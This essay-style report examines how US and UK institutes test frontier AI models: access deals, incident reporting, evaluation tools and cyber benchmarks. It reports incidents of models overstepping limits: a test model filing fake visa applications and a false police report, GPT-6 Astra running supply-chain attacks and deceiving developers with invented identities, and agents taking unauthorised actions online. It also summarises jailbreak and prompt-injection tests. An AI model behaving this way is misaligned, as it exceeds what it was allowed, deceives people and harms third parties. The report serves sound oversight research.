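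During testing, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department did not process any of them. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, Anthropic detected this and several other incidents in late September, including a false report of a killing sent to the Philadelphia police.

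Anthropic took about four months to notice the first application, then roughly one or two more weeks to tell the State Department. A reporting duty can shorten only the second delay. Shortening the first would require better monitoring by the company, or outsiders who can watch its models during tests.

The promises Anthropic made in June might not have covered such a case, in which its own test had gone wrong. The company had agreed to tell the government about jailbreaks, misuse and malicious activity, which usually involve someone outside the company trying to do harm.

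### The October demand for incident reports

On 9 October Axios published a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had created five days earlier to coordinate AI policy. The group said that AI companies had a national security obligation to notify the government and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". According to RMF24, officials also said that they would not tolerate late reports, and that they expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and Anthropic to compensate those affected.

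The statement did not specify a penalty or a means of enforcement. An official demand alone does not create a legal duty for a private company. That normally takes a law or a regulation based on one. Some states have their own incident-reporting laws, which are separate from this demand.

In an interview on 17 October, the head of the force, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The statement of 9 October had therefore probably not imposed any. The force must send Trump its recommendations within 120 days of its creation, by the start of February 2027.

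The demand may still have some effect, because Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and a company that ignored him would risk a hostile response from officials who do have legal powers. But the demand leaves much to the developer's judgement, including whether an odd event in a test counts as an incident. The demand alone scores 1 for information and 0 for sanctions.

### The FTC inquiry

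The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has a stronger legal right to information. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

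Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the FTC's demands ran to 50 pages and covered security failures, safeguards, privacy and promotional material. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at several other unnamed companies. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors that it might attract disproportionate scrutiny.

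This raises the federal government's information score to 2, because the companies have a legal duty to answer. The score goes no higher because no published account shows the commission forcing an unwilling developer to comply. The duty covers only matters the FTC may investigate, which might not include a dangerous capability that a company has not misrepresented and that has not harmed consumers. When Keith reported the inquiry, the commission had not said whether it had found any violation.

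FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. His dual role could help the force learn which incidents companies tend to miss or report late. Through the FTC's demands, officials can ask Anthropic and OpenAI for internal records of the 2026 incidents instead of relying on what the companies chose to publish, although those records will not include incidents that neither company has noticed.

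## Can the UK institute test without permission?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict an American developer's models. The British government has no comparable power over the companies that build most frontier models. UK AISI can test an open-weight model or a product already on sale without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. The US government can interrupt that access too, as became clear in September 2026.

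### Early access, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. The UK AI Safety Institute says it began pre-deployment testing in the months before February 2024. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered models that were already public.

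Meanwhile, Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test their next models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Computer Weekly reported that a House of Commons committee was concerned by these reports because companies had volunteered for such testing at the Bletchley summit. Outsiders could not tell how common the problem was, since developers rarely discuss unannounced models.

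Access improved that year. UK AISI and the American institute jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, with the consent of Anthropic and OpenAI. By November, UK AISI had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials said that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". They also wanted to work with more companies, which ministers' promised legislation would make easier.

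### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after that date. Google had earlier refused to confirm whether any government body had taken part in testing. Neither Google nor UK AISI has said which safeguards were on when UK AISI tested the model.

On 29 August a cross-party group of British parliamentarians wrote a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". TIME counted 60 signatories, while the campaign group PauseAI lists 63 on its page for the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025).

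Google DeepMind replied in a statement to Fortune (2025) that it was honouring its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The statement is consistent with what Google told TIME, but it omits when the checks took place. A test after release can still help a company fix a weakness, but it can't inform the decision to release the model.

The government had little leverage over Google. Asked about Google's compliance in July, technology minister Feryal Clark had already replied that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

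### The renaming and the agreements with developers

The government had renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, six months before the letter. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the new name as part of a wider shift from "safety" to "security" that also affected the American institute.

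The renaming gave the institute no new right to access models, and its work changed less than the new name suggests. Since then it has published research on fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which fits the new remit. But it has also written on its blog about persuasion, models that flatter their users, and whether chatbots misinform voters, and it has continued testing for hacking and biological risks, which had been central from the start.

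Access still depended on separate arrangements with each developer. OpenAI calls its agreement with UK AISI voluntary, and in September 2025 the institute described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic the same way. It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December. In May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on helping society withstand AI-related harm.

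In practice, the developers supply models and technical information, and the institute supplies tests and findings. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the institute its unprotected models, unreleased filters, internal policy guidance and specially made tools. Anthropic let the institute study an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 that autumn.

None of these descriptions includes a right for UK AISI to refuse or delay a release. The institute's founding paper had already ruled out any responsibility for release decisions. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie points out that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't compel it to.

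### Claude Mythos Preview

The table covers some of the models that UK AISI tested or hoped to test in 2026. Cyber classifiers are a model's filters against hacking.

| Model | What the developer decided | Timing | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave access | Findings published six days after the April announcement | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI gave access | Summer | Cyber classifiers off |
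| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI gave access | Before public release in September | Cyber classifiers off |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic did not give access | No test before launch on 1 September | No test |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google gave access | By 12 October | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI gave access | Findings published on 1 December | Cyber safeguards off |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute can buy access to most models after launch, but it could not have tested Mythos Preview without Anthropic's consent.

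The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of hacking exercise both institutes had used in their 2024 tests. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then describes a harder test, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

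Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

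Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a later version of the model solved it in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic had given the institute access to more than one version.

UK AISI designed both sets of tests and could have supplied everything they needed except the model. Its report does not say whether Anthropic switched off any filters, so a filter may have caused some of the failures.

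### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI needed more help from the developer to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it would have "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" test the model, so OpenAI chose the testers. It had also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers. UK AISI received the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off.

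The testers gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulation to see whether it would attack systems outside the permitted ones. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

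GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers could therefore read at least some of its reasoning, which helped them tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate excuse. They warned that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

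OpenAI's own safety report was more favourable. It rated Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 OpenAI coding tasks. Both results could be right, since a model might behave better in ordinary programming and worse when it has a chance to hack something. But if OpenAI had not given UK AISI access, the public would have had only the company's result. The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

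The institute could have waited for the public version, bought access and run the same simulation. But OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this kind of behaviour, so the test would mostly have measured the safeguards. The testers needed OpenAI's permission to switch the safeguards off and see what the model would do without them.

The same was true of Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. UK AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. Earlier simulations contained a planted route for the attacker to find, but this one didn't. The model started without login details and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) belonging to the administrator in the simulated company's research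 division.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK institute's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to pass. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

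The institute listed many reasons for caution. There was no human security team, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings made internal systems easier to reach than intended. Even so, the NCSC called the result a significant step up and told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The tests are therefore already useful to the British state, whether or not developers act on them.

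### An accident during testing

Deep access also creates risks for the tester. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them a live internet connection so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

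According to OpenAI, the testers intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. UK AISI accepts that this may have contributed to the incident. It disclosed the incident itself and described changes to its security in October.

A developer could reasonably cite such an accident as a reason to limit access, especially to a version without safeguards. A law that compelled access would have to deal with the same problem, probably by setting security standards for testers as well as duties for companies.

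### Refused access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access to it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of its models, and that similar bodies in the United States had been given access. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

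Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision to skip the tests a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

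Later that month Politico reported that the White House had played a part in Anthropic's decision. Its Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

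UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American review, so the two accounts are compatible if the Americans tested it first. In that case the British testers would have had to wait, and waiting leaves them less time before a launch even when the developer is willing to let them test.

British ministers had faced a similar problem in June, when the American export order cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied Washington for an exemption, but one source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Access returned only when the US government lifted the order for everyone.

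This time lobbying worked, and on 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that UK AISI would again be able to test the leading models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the institute had resumed its tests, including one of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said a country dependent on foreign technology had to be realistic about how permanent any deal could be.

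UK AISI therefore needs the developer to agree and the US government not to object. A British law could require companies that sell in the UK to allow testing, but they would face conflicting demands if American officials told them to keep a model in the US.

### The promised law

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The new government was more tentative in its first King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation in July 2024. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

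According to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the planned bill would have made companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turned UK AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Its effect would have depended on the drafting. The Bletchley statement was so vague that simply making it binding would not have established which models a company had to hand over or when.

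The government was expected to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared. It then signalled a consultation for late 2025, but had not published it by the following spring, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026, published under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, listed no bill on frontier AI.

Pressure from Parliament grew that month. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The non-profit ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and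 this one lacked the government's backing.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was a more immediate route because it was already in the House of Lords. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to it on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and was looking at how the bill could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services.

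The most detailed proposal came in November from the Commons committee that covers business and science. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's report, which identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of powers to halt unsafe development or deployment. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's release.

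So far, the government has asked companies to cooperate. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the start of December, reported that Burnham had pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks. He asked companies to be transparent, offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation and promised to seek an international agreement through the G20. The statement does not announce a power to demand a model from companies.

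On the 0 to 3 scale, the UK therefore scores 1 for access, the same score as the 2023 promise of "priority access" on which the institute was built. Testers can see far more of a model than they could then, but companies can still lawfully stop cooperating. Information also scores 1, because companies' commitments to disclose their safety work are voluntary. Sanctions score 0. Exit scores 1, because Anthropic faced criticism for withholding Mythos 5.1 but kept its British customers.

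### Does trust win deeper access than compulsion?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that companies show more to a tester they trust. A law has to specify what a company must hand over, and a company that expects a penalty has reason to hand over only that. The law may not cover useful material such as a half-finished filter or a candid list of weaknesses. De Zoete told MPs that his institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the institute was the only foreign institution to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing.

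What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 supports much of this. Both showed UK AISI parts of their safeguards that customers never see. The British testers were also skilled enough to be worth inviting, because they found weaknesses that the companies then fixed. A new regulator with no technical reputation might have had to argue for months about what counted as adequate access.

But these examples come from companies that wanted to take part. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late, Meta reportedly shared nothing before release in early 2024, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 despite several years of cooperation. Trust led to deep access to some models and none to others, and the developer or its government decided each time. A testing regime also needs to cover models that companies would rather not share, and goodwill is least likely to help with those.

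The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that compulsion makes companies less open. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company offered American testers more access and help. In September it gave Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the US but not to UK AISI, which should have been one of the last to lose access if trust mattered most. But Anthropic is an American company and the White House had asked it to wait, so the episode shows more about American influence than about whether trust or legal force generally works better.

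Another objection to compulsion is that companies might launch their models elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK relative to the US, and 11% in the EU, which regulates technology companies more heavily. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. These figures suggest that tougher rules may lead developers to delay or withhold some releases, but they can't show how a British testing law would affect companies. Developers would give up less by avoiding the UK, which is a much smaller market than the EU, but a narrow testing duty might also burden them less than the full range of European rules.

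The Commons committee's plan is meant to keep both advantages. UK AISI would go on working with developers and advising ministers, while the separate regulator would require independent checks and deal with companies that refused. The hard part would be deciding what the two bodies could tell each other. Developers might stop showing the institute their weaknesses if it passed on everything it learned, but without those findings the regulator could miss the best evidence the state had.

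## Do their own software and computers make institutes self-sufficient?

In September 2026, UK AISI had its own test software, its own simulated networks and guaranteed time on a national supercomputer. It still could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, because Anthropic did not supply the model. An evaluation needs tasks, software to run them, computers, staff and a model, and some of these are much easier for an institute to acquire than others.

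| Input | Can an institute own it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Yes | They lose value once models have trained on them |
| Test software | Yes | It needs a model to test |
| Computers | Yes, or it can rent them | Closed models run on the developer's computers |
| Staff | It can hire them | They can leave |
| Open-weight model | It can keep a copy | The best ones trail the best closed models |
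| Closed model | No | The developer decides who uses it, and how |

### How Inspect works

Inspect is open-source software for running evaluations. UK AISI released it in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, every evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the tasks, usually a prompt with a correct answer or marking guidance. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending the prompt once or by letting the model work as an agent over many steps. The scorer marks the answer.

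In a capture-the-flag challenge, the dataset supplies the instructions, the files the model needs and the flag, a piece of hidden text the model must find. Inspect copies the files into a sandbox, and the solver runs the model there as an agent until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. One example in the documentation allows three attempts and 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the submission contains the flag. Testers can read the full log to see, for instance, whether the model failed or refused.

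Inspect can use a language model to mark free-text answers. By default this is the model being tested, so testers have to choose a different one if they don't want a model to mark its own work. If they choose a closed model, they depend on a developer for the marking as well.

Anyone can use Inspect, which comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and works with more than 20 model providers. The US institute ran its 2026 evaluations of Chinese models with Inspect's built-in agent, which makes it easier for the British and American testers to repeat each other's work.

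Inspect doesn't come with a model, so the user has to name one to start a test. It can run an open-weight model from a copy on the tester's own machines, but a closed model usually requires an API key, a code that identifies the customer to the developer's servers. If the developer cancels the key, the software still works, but the institute can't use it to test that model.

### Private tasks and DualChem

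Besides keeping some test questions private, an institute needs to choose its own benchmarks, because developers can choose to report only those on which their models do well. In April 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

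Some of CAISI's benchmarks were private, including PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven percentage points on a well-known public test of software engineering (74% against 81%), but by 34 points on PortBench (44% against 78%). PortBench may be harder, so the larger gap does not prove that DeepSeek had trained on the public test. But CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

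Institutes can also commission tasks from contractors. Scale AI, which builds testing tools for governments and businesses, made the DualChem benchmark with the US institute under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem's 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

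DualChem consists of realistic questions whose answers have both good and bad uses, such as how to carry out a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of plainly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their assessments of how sensitive a question was differed significantly from the experts', and they usually answered questions even when they identified them as dual-use. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

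The accuracy figures show that models can often help with this kind of chemistry, but they do not measure how much further a novice would get with a model than with a textbook. Scale also kept the questions private, so outsiders cannot check them. An institute that commissions its tests relies less on developers' benchmarks but more on a contractor. It can reduce that reliance on the contractor by keeping a full copy of the questions and enough staff to write new ones.

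Institutes can lose staff more easily than tasks or software. techUK (2024) reported that in its early months the UK institute tripled its technical research capacity and recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI. She later became its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government. People who have worked at a developer know how these models behave and what to ask for, and the government did not need any company's consent to hire them. But staff can resign, as the US institute's director did in 2026 after a few months.

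### Britain's public supercomputers

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of British public supercomputers for researchers, companies and government. The most powerful, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the computer's total cost at more than £300 million over five or six years.

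Isambard-AI can perform about 21 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second at its peak. At that rate, it would take 55 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a training run under President Biden's 2023 order. Real programs run well below the peak, but using a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so the machine should be large enough for most evaluations.

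In April 2026, the second AIRR machine, at Cambridge, was Dawn. It was smaller than the first, with about 1,024 Intel chips, according to Narayan's (2026) parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith in place of Dawn. The government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

UK AISI does not have to compete with other researchers for time on these machines. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), guarantees the institute a dedicated track and lets it decide how to use its allocation. The guarantee does not specify how many chips or hours the institute gets, so outsiders cannot work out its share.

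Other testers have to apply, and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. The simplest offers academics, companies and other British organisations up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months. That would run eight chips for about seven weeks, or all of Isambard-AI for less than two hours. A second route gives small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 hours. The largest allocations, up to 1.4 million hours, are for scientific priorities such as fusion and medical research.

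The institute uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced AI, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants*. A large public computer is very useful to the institute's team whose research requires direct access to models' weights. It helps much less with tests of closed models, because those models stay on the developers' servers and the institute can run its side of the tests on fairly ordinary machines.

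*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) explains that Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is suitable only for material classified as "Official", the lowest of three British tiers. A developer could in principle send its weights there, but it would probably want stronger protection for its most valuable asset. Tests that use secret information about threats would also have to run elsewhere.

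Institutes can manage without their own supercomputer. The US institute hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips. Running the tests is also cheap compared with building a supercomputer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs roughly $85 with each of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

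### Tests of DeepSeek and its successors

An institute can run its own copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, using its own testing software. It can repeat a test for as long as it likes, and the developer cannot change that copy or watch the testing.

The US institute published its first large evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's service.

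The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

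These results apply to the downloaded model. DeepSeek's own app might have extra filters that the testers never saw. The report also had a political purpose. The administration had told the institute in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as proof that American AI "dominates". This is a reason to examine the choice of tests and comparison models closely, but other researchers can download the same weights and check many of the results.

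CAISI's later reports were more favourable to Chinese models in some respects. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed, CAISI used a method from exam research called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

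p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted the abilities to a points scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time. CAISI plotted such scores against release dates and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

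The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals, so these results show how easy it is to misuse through prompts alone.

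The next model, Kimi K3, shows what testers gain from having the weights. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

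The testers still learned a good deal about Kimi K3, which completed "The Last Ones", the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights, so testers could then run any tests they had been unable to run in July.

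### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models were as capable as closed ones, institutes could learn most of what they need without asking anyone. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

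The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels, from work for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second is a set of simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", which each model attempted ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on long attacks, and the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better.

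UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model might also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The gap between open-weight and closed models could also widen again. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured, and it warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. On these figures, an institute that tested only open-weight models would learn about each new level of hacking ability roughly half a year after the leading developers had reached it. UK AISI wants to use that half-year to help organisations prepare, so it needs access to closed models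 before open-weight models catch up.

### What ordinary paid access can show

Once a closed model is on sale, an institute can buy access like any other customer. That access is enough to answer some important questions about the product as people use it.

The US institute's assessment of GLM-5.2 included several tests of this kind. For the safeguard and security tests, CAISI ran American models with the same protections as the public versions. It sent them 30 openly malicious hacking requests, then repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. It also hid hostile instructions in simulated emails, documents and calendar entries to see whether an agent would obey them. A paying customer could run similar tests without a special version of the model, unless the developer stopped them.

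A developer's terms of service may forbid customers to attack the safeguards or ask for help with weapons, which evaluators have to do. As UK AISI explains, closed models are available only through interfaces that their developers control, so the company can monitor requests, block them with classifiers and ban users. A tester sending hundreds of malicious prompts looks much like an attacker, and the company might close the account without knowing who the customer is. It might also close the account knowing that the customer is an institute.

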